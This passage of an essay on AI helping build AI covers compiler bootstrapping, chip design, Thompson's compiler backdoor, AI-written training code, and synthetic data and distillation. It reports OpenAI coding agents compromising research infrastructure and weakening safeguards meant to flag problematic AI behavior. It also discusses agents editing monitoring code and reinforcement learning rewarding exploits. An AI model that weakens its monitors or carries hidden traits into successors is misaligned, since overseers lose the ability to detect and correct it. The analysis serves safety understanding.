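One reason to expect a trade-off between speed and legibility is that reviewing changes takes time. If an agent makes 200 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to read, reviewing them takes 50 hours. A laboratory can hire more reviewers, read only a sample or slow the agent down, but competition makes the last option unattractive. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a model run faster, and less where they are hard to check, as in designing architectures. But an easy automatic check also lets a laboratory keep a change that nobody understands. Over many cycles, such changes can build on one another until explaining the latest requires explaining all the earlier ones.

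Comparing the routes weakens this argument. The fastest loop in the table above edits readable scaffolds, while pretraining takes months and produces weights that nobody can read. A short cycle can also make effects easier to predict, because an engineer can test one small change at a time and undo it if it fails. When a laboratory combines fifty changes in one three-month training run, it may never learn which of them caused a problem. AI can help reviewers by summarizing edits and pointing out unusual ones, though the reviewers then need a way to check the summaries.

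Within any one route, a faster feedback loop leaves people less time to examine each change. Speed doesn't make a change unreadable, but people will probably understand less unless someone deliberately protects that time. One way to do so, proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is for companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it for their own AI research. He compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait.

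Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because research continued with the previous AI system, which was only slightly worse. They present this as a weakness, since Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two. The result is more encouraging for legibility, because if the takeoff model is right, researchers could have two months to study every new system before it helps build the next, with a total delay of about four months.

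## Compilers and chip design software: earlier cases of computers improving computers

Nobody has measured how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research, but two older feedback loops have decades of history. Programmers have used compilers to build better compilers since the late 1950s, and engineers have used each generation of computers to design the next. Both practices continue today, and neither has led to runaway progress.

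### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates source code, which people write and read, into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor carries out. The translated file is called a binary. A good compiler also optimizes the program. For example, if a program recalculates the same value a million times, the compiler can move that calculation so that it runs only once.

A compiler is itself a program, so programmers can write it in the language it translates and then use it to compile its own source code. This is called bootstrapping. It raises the question of where the first binary comes from.

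Timothy Hart and Michael Levin of MIT solved this in 1962 for Lisp, the main programming language of early AI research. Lisp already had an interpreter, a program that carries out source code directly, though slowly, without translating it first. McCarthy (1985), in *LISP 1.5 Programmers Manual*, gives the steps:

1. Hart and Levin wrote and debugged the compiler as a set of Lisp functions, which the interpreter could run.
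2. They told the compiler to compile itself. This took more than five minutes on an IBM 7090, because the interpreter was still running most of the compiler for most of that time.
3. They punched out the result in assembly language, a readable form of machine code, so that nobody would have to repeat the slow step.
4. To make a new copy of the Lisp system, they read that version back in.

Compiled programs ran 10 to 100 times as fast as interpreted ones. Olsen, in *The First Lisp Compiler*, quotes a typical figure of 40 from Hart and Levin's memo and notes that the gain could be this large because the interpreter was not especially efficient. At 40 times the speed, the compiler could have repeated its five-minute job in about eight seconds, but a third run would have been no faster.

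### Why the speed-up happens once

Suppose programmers add an optimization to a compiler that makes every program it translates run twice as fast. Call the old compiler's binary C₀ and the new source code S. The programmers translate S three times, each time with the binary they have just made:

C₁ = C₀(S), C₂ = C₁(S), C₃ = C₂(S)

If the old compiler takes 60 minutes to translate S, and applying the new optimization takes no extra time, the results are as follows.

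| Binary | Programs it translates | Time it needs to translate S |
|---|---|---|
| C₀ | Run at the old speed | 60 minutes |
| C₁ | Run twice as fast | 60 minutes |
| C₂ | Run twice as fast | 30 minutes |
| C₃ | Run twice as fast | 30 minutes |

C₁ applies the new optimization to other programs but is itself slow, because the old compiler translated it. C₂ runs faster because C₁ applied the optimization when translating it. C₃ should match C₂ byte for byte, because C₁ and C₂ are both translations of S and so follow the same procedure and produce the same output, though C₂ does so more quickly. The process has then reached a fixed point, and further rounds would change nothing.

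Compiler developers rely on this as a test. GCC, a widely used free compiler, normally builds itself three times, and its developers can compare the last two results. According to GCC's *Makefile Targets*, these should match "regardless of how it itself was compiled". A mismatch usually means that the second compiler has translated GCC incorrectly, which GCC's installation guide describes as a potentially serious bug. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, is built in a similar way. According to rustc-dev-guide's *What Bootstrapping does*, a downloaded recent version (stage 0) builds stage 1, which builds the stage 2 compiler that users install. An optional stage 3 checks that the result stays the same.

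Bootstrapping therefore has almost complete closure, since one command can run every stage, but it produces no recursive gain after the second build. It cannot find new optimizations. GCC can be made slightly faster by recording which parts of its own code run most often and using that record when it rebuilds itself. Early experiments with this produced a compiler about 7 percent faster. But people designed that procedure too, and repeating it on the same source code would add little.

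In a second, weaker loop, a compiler helps programmers write its next version. The first Rust compiler, long since abandoned, was written in OCaml. Today the only way to build a modern Rust compiler is with a slightly older one. Once that older version supports a new language feature, the developers can use it in the compiler's own source code, so each release gives them somewhat better tools for writing the next. This passes the easier test for recursive self-improvement, but it also shows that passing can mean little, because progress still depends on how quickly people think of improvements and write the code.

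### From drawing boards to automatic layout

Chip design does not reach a fixed point in the same way, because a faster computer lets engineers design a larger chip. Around 1970, engineers did much of the design work by hand. Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had about 2,300 transistors. Its designers drew the layout on paper, then had the pattern cut into sheets of red film and shrunk with a camera.

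Circuit simulation was the first of the tools that changed chip design. In the early 1970s, Laurence Nagel and Donald Pederson at Berkeley developed SPICE, a program that takes a list of a circuit's components and connections and calculates the voltages over time. At every junction, the current flowing in must equal the current flowing out. This gives a set of equations, which SPICE solves again for each small step in time. Engineers could use it to find many faults before paying a factory to make the chip.

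In the late 1970s Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway of Xerox simplified the design rules for chips. They expressed the minimum widths and gaps in a layout as multiples of a single length, so a design could shrink when factories learned to print finer lines. Designers no longer needed to know the details of one factory's process. In 1979 students and researchers at a dozen universities sent designs over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and had working chips about a month after the deadline. One of those designs was Jim Clark's Geometry Engine, which led to the Silicon Graphics workstations that engineers later used for computer-aided design.

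By then chips were outgrowing the people who drew them. Logic synthesis, which spread through the industry in the 1980s, let an engineer describe what a circuit should do and left the choice of logic gates to software. The software rewrites logical formulas into cheaper equivalents:

(a AND b) OR (a AND c) = a AND (b OR c)

The left side needs three gates and the right side needs two. Logic synthesis is in effect a compiler for circuits, and one of its pioneers, Robert Brayton, wrote a Lisp compiler before Hart and Levin wrote theirs.

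The next step is to place the gates so that the wires between them are short, since long wires make a chip slow and hard to connect. In 1983 Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi of IBM published simulated annealing, a method they applied to this problem. The program swaps two parts and measures the total length of wire. It keeps any swap that shortens the wire. If the swap adds a length Δ, the program keeps it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a setting that starts high and gradually falls. Accepting some bad swaps early lets the program escape from layouts that no single swap can improve.

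Engineers could not design a modern processor, with its tens of billions of transistors, without computers that were themselves designed using earlier computers. But larger chips also give the design software more work. If the number of parts doubles and the work of placing them grows as the 1.5 power of that number, the work rises 2.8 times, and a computer twice as fast takes 1.4 times as long as the old one took on the smaller chip. Much of the gain from each new generation of computers went into handling the added work of designing the next generation of chips.

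### Why neither loop ran away

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting proposed a counterpart for compilers. Proebsting's law, as quoted in *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), is that compiler advances double computing power every 18 years.

Proebsting's slightly tongue-in-cheek estimate compares the speeds of typical programs compiled with and without optimization. If optimization makes them four times as fast, and researchers have worked on it for 36 years, that is two doublings in 36 years, or one every 18 years. Proebsting picked the 4 and the 36 so that the answer would echo the 18 months often given for Moore's law.

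In *On Proebsting's Law*, Scott (2001) measured how much compiler optimization sped up 17 standard test programs. The eight ordinary programs ran 3.3 times as fast on average, and the nine scientific ones 8.1 times as fast. One of the ordinary programs was the compiler GCC, which ran 2.8 times as fast, so even a compiler gains only modestly from optimization. Spread over the 45 years since 1955, the average gains were a little under 3 percent a year for ordinary programs and a little under 5 percent for scientific ones, while hardware was improving by about 60 percent a year.

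These figures probably understate what compilers contributed. The compiler in Scott's test still did some optimization with the setting off, and Computational Complexity's *Moore's Law of Code Optimization* (2015) mentions that some compiler techniques eventually move into the hardware, where they count as hardware progress. Neither correction is likely to close a gap between 5 percent and 60 percent. A better objection is that speed is the wrong thing to measure. Compilers let people write in convenient languages with little loss of speed, which made programmers more productive, including those who write compilers. Proebsting suggested that researchers should work on programmer productivity instead.

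There is also a limit to how much a compiler can improve a program. It has to preserve what the program does, so it mostly removes waste, starting with the easiest to remove, and can rarely replace a slow method with a fundamentally better one.

Chips had far more room to improve, and transistor density grew exponentially for decades, but keeping up that pace took more and more people. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covers an earlier version of the study, reports that research productivity fell by about 6.8 percent a year, enough to halve it every ten years. It fell even though the researchers had much better computers and design software each decade.

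The steadiness of Moore's law is weak evidence of how much computers helped to improve later computers. An article in Communications of the ACM describes the law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip companies treated it as a target and pushed the technology to meet it. Doubling the density requires reducing the width and height of each component by about 30 percent, which engineers could plan for. If companies hired as many researchers as the schedule required, the steady growth reflects their planning as well as the technology.

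### Whether the precedent carries over to AI

Neither compilers nor chip design software took over the inventive work. A compiler applies optimizations that people thought of, and a placement program searches for short wires because people decided that short wires matter. Computers became a thousand times faster without a matching increase in the number of people who could invent a new kind of transistor.

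Bloom and colleagues found that over about four decades, chip density doubled some 20 times while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of density. If chips had been able to do the research, and the supply of researchers had grown in step with density, effort would have risen about a millionfold, which could have been more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of improving chips. The comparison is crude, since density is not the same as research ability and new chips also need experiments and factories. But it shows that ideas getting harder to find does not rule out acceleration if the supply of researchers can grow faster than the difficulty.

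I find this reply persuasive about the past, but it does not settle what happens next.

Drawing chip layouts and choosing logic gates were skilled jobs until software took them over and engineers moved to the work that remained. AI could repeat this pattern with higher-level work, as it did in the ZGCM team, where agents ran experiments and people did most of the design. If people still have to do some part of research, that part will limit the pace, as it did before. Less may be left for people this time, because language models, which now also help design chips, can propose ideas, unlike the older tools. Even then, two of the older limits would remain: a program contains only so much waste to remove, and a factory takes years to build.

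### A backdoor with no source code

Bootstrapping also produced the classic example of a hidden property that one generation of a tool passes to the next. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, begins his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), with a harmless case.

C programmers write `\n` for a new line. Suppose they want to add `\v` for a vertical tab, which has the character code 11. The C compiler is itself a C program, and the existing binary rejects `\v`, so they first write the number 11 into the compiler's source code and compile it. The new binary accepts `\v`, so they can now replace the 11 in the source code with `\v`. Every later compiler will still translate `\v` correctly, even though the number is now stored only in the binaries, each of which compiles it into the next. Thompson thought this was as close to a learning program as anything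 he had seen.

Thompson then used the same trick for a backdoor:

1. He added code that made the compiler recognize the Unix login program and insert a second password, known to him, that would open any account.
2. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would notice this, so he added code that made the compiler recognize its own source code and insert both pieces of hidden code.
3. He compiled this version and installed the binary as the official compiler.
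4. He removed both additions from the source code.

From then on, anyone who compiled the clean source code with the installed compiler got another compromised compiler that put the backdoor into the login program. Reading every line of both programs' source code would not reveal the backdoor. Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force critique of the Multics operating system. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) cites Paul Karger and Roger Schell's 1974 security evaluation of Multics.

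The three-stage build would not catch a well-made version of this attack. If C₀ carries the hidden code, so do C₁, C₂ and C₃, and the last two still match. The same source code has two fixed points, one clean and one compromised, and the starting binary determines which one the build reaches. According to *Trusting Trust*, a programmer's notes that draw on online comments, Thompson did carry out the attack inside his organization, but a colleague noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. A bug in the backdoor added a character to one of its text strings with every generation.

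Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a defense that uses the fixed point. First, a second compiler of separate origin, T, translates the suspect compiler's source code. The resulting binary looks different from the suspect one because T makes different choices, but it should follow the same procedure. That binary then translates the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is clean, the result should match, byte for byte, what the suspect compiler produces from its own source code. If the suspect compiler carries Thompson's backdoor, the two will differ. T may have faults, as long as they do not affect this translation in the same way. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source code, so someone still has to check the source code itself for a backdoor.

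This defense works because source code determines exactly what a clean binary should contain. AI models have no such standard, because no readable source specifies what their weights should be. A laboratory could look for traits passed on through model-written text by training a second copy of the model on text from an unrelated model and comparing how the two copies behave. The copies would behave differently even if both were clean, so the laboratory would have to work out which differences mattered.

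## AI-written training code and research infrastructure

A compiler translates programs that people have written. Coding agents now write many of the programs themselves, including those that leading laboratories use to train new models:

- A data pipeline collects text, removes duplicates, converts the rest into tokens and feeds it to the processors in shuffled order.
- Distributed training code splits one run across many chips. Each chip stores part of the network, and the chips constantly exchange results.
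- An experiment launcher reads a file of settings, reserves chips, starts the run and records what happens, so a researcher can test twenty variants without starting each by hand.
- Monitoring code tracks the error on the training text, watches for failing machines and alerts someone when a number looks wrong.

Much of the remaining work is debugging. Crashes are obvious, but other bugs let the run continue while making the model slightly worse, and the team may not find out for weeks, if ever. Faulty training code can unintentionally determine what a model learns.

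### How an agent fixes a bug

Suppose a training run restarts after a hardware failure, and its error then falls faster than it should. An engineer gives an agent the logs and access to the repository, which holds the team's code and its history. The agent might proceed like this:

1. It searches the repository for the code that restarts a run. After a restart, the data pipeline goes back to the beginning of the shuffled text, so the model is training on passages it has already seen, which are easier to predict.
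2. It writes a test that stops a tiny run after ten rounds, restarts it, and checks that the eleventh batch of text matches that of an uninterrupted run. The test fails, which confirms the diagnosis.
3. It edits one line, so that `position = 0` becomes `position = rounds_done * batch_size`.
4. It runs the test again. If the test still fails, the agent reads the error message, makes another edit and repeats.
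5. Once all the tests pass, it opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. A person or another agent reviews it.

At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

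OpenAI has seen a similar change. Several of its teams used to hold office hours for researchers who needed help with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

### How much of the code AI writes

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The figure is the share of merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It is probably an underestimate, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and the untraced lines include files generated by other software. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

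Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere in the same article, it gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. The two comparisons differ slightly because output had already begun to rise in 2025. The company thinks the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

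Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If engineers used to spend half their time on such work, and every change still needs as much of it as before, even instant coding could only double the amount of code they merge. For an eightfold rise, coding would have to have taken at least seven-eighths of their time. More likely, much of the new code needs less thought per line, or engineers now have Claude write code that they would once have done without.

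Anthropic gives an example of such extra work from April 2026, when Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic had long put the work off and would hardly have assigned someone to it for four years, so Claude did not save four years of labor. In a study of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, Epoch AI likewise treats the time people would need to reproduce AI-written code as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI they would build less or build differently.

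AI increased the number of lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of software releases, according to research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang discussed in *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026).

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tries to measure how much of the work AI does, rather than how many lines it writes. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, by this measure, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If an engineer plans a change in detail and has Claude write the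 code, the change would count toward the 80 percent but not the 26 percent.

### How often agents succeed

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents given tasks by researchers finish them without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

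The kind of work mattered even more. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its output. The remaining 75 percent can include tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in, so Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, is too harsh in treating it as a failure rate. Such help is common. In figures that OpenAI published in September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention.

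The gap between monitoring and serving probably has several causes. An agent that monitors a run mostly reads numbers and reports on them, and many problems, such as a sudden rise in error, look alike from one run to the next. Serving code has to handle many requests at once, quickly and correctly, on particular chips. It can pass every test and still fail when two very long requests arrive together. A small rounding difference can also change the model's output without producing an error message.

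The monitoring figure may also overstate the agents' ability. If nine runs in ten are healthy, an agent that always reports "no problem" is right 90 percent of the time without detecting a single fault. A laboratory would also need to know what share of real faults the agents catch.

Success rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. If agents succeed at the rates above, their overall success rate on 50 monitoring tasks and 50 serving tasks is 52 percent. If the researchers notice which tasks go badly and switch to 80 monitoring and 20 serving tasks, the overall rate rises to 68 percent with the same agents. The overall rate can also fall when agents improve, because researchers who trust a better agent may give it harder work. OpenAI found that its researchers delegated more high-level and longer tasks as 2026 went on, and it cautions that its success rates do not isolate changes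 in capability. Sorting tasks by length only partly solves this, since four hours of monitoring work and four hours of serving work fall into the same group.

Anthropic found that success with Claude Code depends on how well users understand the problem they are trying to solve, not on whether they trained as programmers.

Anthropic measures success over whole working sessions. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of sessions in May 2026, up from 26 percent six months earlier. A Claude model judges each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked and needed no corrections. The judge may miss the same errors as the agent, or accept a repair that breaks a week later. The figure also doesn't show whether Claude is better than OpenAI's agents, because the companies group tasks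 differently and their staff delegate different work.

### Speeding up a small training program

Anthropic runs the same test with every model release. It gives the new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats.

| Who did the work | Speed-up |
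|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | About 3 times |
| Skilled person, with four to eight hours | About 4 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 52 times |

If the original program took an hour, it would take 15 minutes after the person's improvements and just over a minute after Mythos Preview's.

The possible speed-up depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and this code evidently contained a great deal. Laboratories have strong reasons to remove waste from an expensive training run before it starts, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its next large model 52 times as fast. The rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speed-up on the same task is better evidence of progress than either number alone. The comparison with people is less exact, since an expert with a month instead of a day might get well beyond a 4-fold speed-up. The task also suits agents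 unusually well, because they can find out within minutes whether an edit helped.

### A repository organized for agents

An agent's success also depends on the code and documents it works with. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how an OpenAI team built a software product in five months without writing any code by hand. Three engineers, later seven, directed Codex, which wrote about a million lines, including the tests and documentation. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. The product is not a training system, but people who maintain training systems would recognize the team's problems.

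Progress was slow at first because Codex lacked tools and information. The team tried putting all its guidance into one long instruction file, but this left less room for the task, and the guidance soon went out of date. They replaced that file with one of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents elsewhere in the repository. Codex could not use decisions that existed only in chat threads or people's heads, so the team wrote those down in the repository too.

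The engineers also gave Codex ways to check its own work. For each change, it can start a separate copy of the product, operate it through a browser and search its logs. If an engineer asks for a startup time below 800 milliseconds, Codex can measure it, edit the code and measure again. Automatic checks enforce rules about which parts of the program may depend on which others, and the error messages include instructions for fixing violations.

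Codex copied bad patterns already in the code, and for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". The team then wrote its preferences down as rules and had agents regularly look for violations and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo doesn't know whether the program's design will stay coherent over several years, and warns other teams not to expect the same results without a similar investment.

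### How quickly better code feeds back

Some improvements help almost immediately. If an agent cuts the running time of a set of tests from ten minutes to two, the next agent to work on that code can try more edits the same afternoon. But this kind of gain runs out once the tests are fast.

In the larger feedback loop, better training code helps produce a model that programs better, but producing that model takes months. Many repairs contribute little to this loop. Claude's two-hour fix, for example, got the training jobs running again but only restored what Anthropic had before the upgrade.

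Human review also limits the gain, as does any other step that AI has not sped up. If a change takes eight hours to write and two to review, and an agent cuts the writing to half an hour, the whole job is only four times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a new bottleneck.

### Reviewing more code than people can read

Code is the most readable thing that AI contributes to later models, at least one edit at a time, but the volume makes it hard to review. Lopopolo's team merged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. A million lines spread over the team's 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each, or more than 2,300 lines per engineer per day. Reading that carefully, at 300 lines an hour, would take almost eight hours a day. The team made human review optional and left nearly all reviewing to other agents.

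At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes before they enter the codebase. The company ran it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the website where people use Claude. This is an improvement, since the company's engineers had missed all of those bugs. But the result may not carry over to training code, where a bug can do damage without causing an incident that anyone notices.

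An automated reviewer may also miss the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code, especially if both run on the same model. Wheeler's defense against compiler backdoors suggests using a reviewer of separate origin as a partial remedy. The Decoder describes a project in which Claude Code and Codex took turns as developer and reviewer while moving about 10,000 lines of an immunology program from one machine learning framework to another.

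People can also check code by comparing what two programs do instead of reading them. In another project that The Decoder covers, a team rebuilt STAR, a genetics program of more than 20,000 lines, in a different programming language, then compared the old and new versions on 10,000 short genetic sequences from yeast. This works for a rewrite because the old program provides the expected answers, but code for a new training method has nothing comparable to check against.

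People can lose track of AI-written code even when it works. One Anthropic employee, describing days when everything breaks, said, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

Losing track of what agents do is most dangerous when they can edit the systems that monitor them. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service used for training. In October, according to EconoTimes, the company reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

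A laboratory that can't read every code change could still require a person to approve any edit to monitoring code, access permissions or tests, and leave routine repairs to automated review. Such a rule would miss indirect effects. If an agent renames a field in a log file, a monitor that searches for the old name may stop raising alarms, even though its own code hasn't changed.

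## Earlier models as sources of training data

Training data is meant to change what a model learns, which training code does mostly by accident. The supply of good human-written text now grows more slowly than the computing power available to train on it, according to *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026). Developers therefore have existing models write part of the data for the next ones.

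### Text, problems and worked reasoning

The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of training data for Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion weights from Arcee AI, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). About 6.5 trillion came from rewriting web pages, 1 trillion were multilingual text and 800 billion were code. The whole mix held 20 trillion tokens, and the model trained on 17 trillion of them. If all the generated text went into the mix, about two-fifths of the mix was synthetic.

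DatologyAI selected good web pages and had models rephrase them, for example as questions and answers or in the tone of a textbook. One page about volcanoes can become an article, a quiz and a lesson. The facts come from the page, so the model that rephrases it does not need to have learned them. Models can also score web pages so that developers can drop the poor ones.

The company Pleias trained models on synthetic text alone. *It's All Training* (2026) describes how the company turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. A model with 600 million weights trained on this text scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than two otherwise identical models trained on ordinary Wikipedia text or educational PDFs, even after those two had extra practice at answering questions. Part of the gain probably came from a frontier model,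 whose output Pleias had used to train its text generators.

Models can also write practice problems if something supplies correct answers. Pleias took about 3,000 mathematics templates, changed the numbers and had software recalculate the solutions. For example, if a template asks how long a 240-kilometer trip takes at 80 kilometers an hour, the software can change the figures to 300 and 60 and calculate the new answer of five hours.

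A reasoning trace records the steps that lead to an answer. Pleias measured what the traces contributed by removing them and retraining the 600-million-weight model on the same questions and answers. Accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 24.3 to 22.0 percent, while multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed.

### Distillation

In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher, which is often larger and more expensive to run. In the simplest version, the teacher writes text and the student learns to predict it, one token at a time. The student learns more from each token if it also receives the probabilities that the teacher gave to all the tokens it could have written. At each position, training then minimizes

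L = − Σ p_T(v) ln p_S(v)

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, and the sum runs over all tokens. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

Suppose a sentence begins "She poured milk into her", and only four words can follow.

| Next word | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
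| tea | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| cereal | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| shoe | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

If the teacher writes "coffee" and the students see only that word, both have a loss of −ln 0.6, or 0.51, and student B gets no information about how unlikely "shoe" is. If the students see the teacher's full probabilities, student A's loss is 0.93 and student B's is 1.92, and training moves B's probability from "shoe" to "tea". Student B could also learn this from single words, but it would need many similar sentences to estimate how often each word occurs.

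A student that trains only on the teacher's text gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text while the teacher supplies its probabilities at every position. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, use a common loss for this:

L = Σ p_S(v) ln [p_S(v) / p_T(v)]

On-policy distillation penalizes the student most for favoring tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek first trained specialist models in separate domains with reinforcement learning, then used on-policy distillation in place of its previous model's mixed reinforcement learning stage.

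### Tasks and environments

An agent learning to manage email or make purchases needs a place to practice where its mistakes don't affect real accounts. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes six replica applications, including an email service, a calendar and a marketplace. The developers refined each replica until it behaved as the original had in recordings of people using it, which typically took three to five rounds. Software resets the database between attempts, so mistakes don't carry over from one attempt to the next. A language model that can inspect the database proposes the tasks, which helps it ask only for things that exist there.

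In *MintAct* (2026), a coding agent builds both the environments and the tasks, and revises them until the tasks are solvable. The project used about 16,300 tasks in 3,348 environments for reinforcement learning. Other collections listed in *EnvSched* (2026) range from 85 to 1,000 environments. CLI-Gym, a system included in the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), has agents deliberately break working computer setups to produce errors to learn from. A repair must exist because the setup worked before.

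Even a solvable task can train a model to do the wrong thing. If the quickest way to "book" a flight on a replica website is to exploit a bug in its payment page, reinforcement learning will reward the exploit.

### How a student can surpass its teacher

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would be exactly as good as the teacher. It can do better if it learns only from the teacher's successes. Suppose the teacher solves a certain problem in 20 percent of its attempts, and makes 16 independent attempts. The chance that at least one is correct is

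1 − 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 0.97

On average, about three of the 16 solutions are correct. A checker, such as a program that runs code against tests, keeps only those. The student trains on them and may then solve similar problems on the first try much more often than the teacher did. It can then become the teacher for another round. Chen and colleagues explain that STaR, an early method, works this way. It samples reasoning traces, fine-tunes the model on those that reach correct answers, and repeats.

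The 97 percent figure assumes that every attempt has the same 20 percent chance of success. A teacher can also average 20 percent by always solving one problem in five and never solving the rest, in which case 16 attempts are no better than one. For a problem that the teacher solves 1 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is only about 15 percent.

Checkers also make mistakes, and these matter most on hard problems. If a checker accepts every correct solution and 5 percent of the wrong ones, about 17 percent of the solutions it accepts are wrong when 20 percent of the teacher's attempts are correct, and about 83 percent are wrong when only 1 percent are correct. Even a perfect check of the final answer accepts solutions that reach it by luck, and the student then learns to imitate their bad reasoning.

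Extra information can also make a teacher better than its student, even when both are the same model. In self-distillation, developers show one copy a reference solution and train another copy, which hasn't seen it, to match the first copy's probabilities. Chen and colleagues warn that the student may learn the teacher's style instead of its knowledge, because a model that has seen the solution tends to write shorter, more direct text.

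Researchers still disagree about whether such training creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. In the 20 percent example, the teacher could already solve the problem. Methods such as R-Zero are meant to keep extending the range of problems a model can solve. One copy of a model generates problems at the edge of another copy's ability, and both improve without human-written tasks. This works well where a program can check the answers. One study in Chen and colleagues' survey found that such loops collapse by default without good checks and careful selection of the training data.

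### What happens when models train on unselected output

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that when models train on the unselected output of earlier models, each generation loses some of the rare content in the original data, and the output eventually has very little variety. They call this model collapse.

Ordinary sampling is part of the cause, and real models add errors of their own. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a perfect model of that collection generates a thousand new documents. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the disease. If the next model trains only on those documents, it can't learn about the disease, and neither can any model after it.

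Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. With none of the original data kept, perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28. When they mixed in a random 10 percent of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

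Developers rarely throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained successive small language models on children's stories. Errors grew when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the originals and those of all earlier generations. Dataset size explained only part of this difference, because performance still declined, though more slowly, with equally large datasets made up entirely of the trained models' stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so keeping a fixed body of good text protected the models even though the text was itself AI-generated.

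Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of this for simple linear models. If new data replace the old, the added error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If data accumulate, each generation makes up a smaller share of the total, and the bound on the added error grows like

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … < 1.65

so it never passes a fixed limit, even though the share of original data shrinks towards zero.

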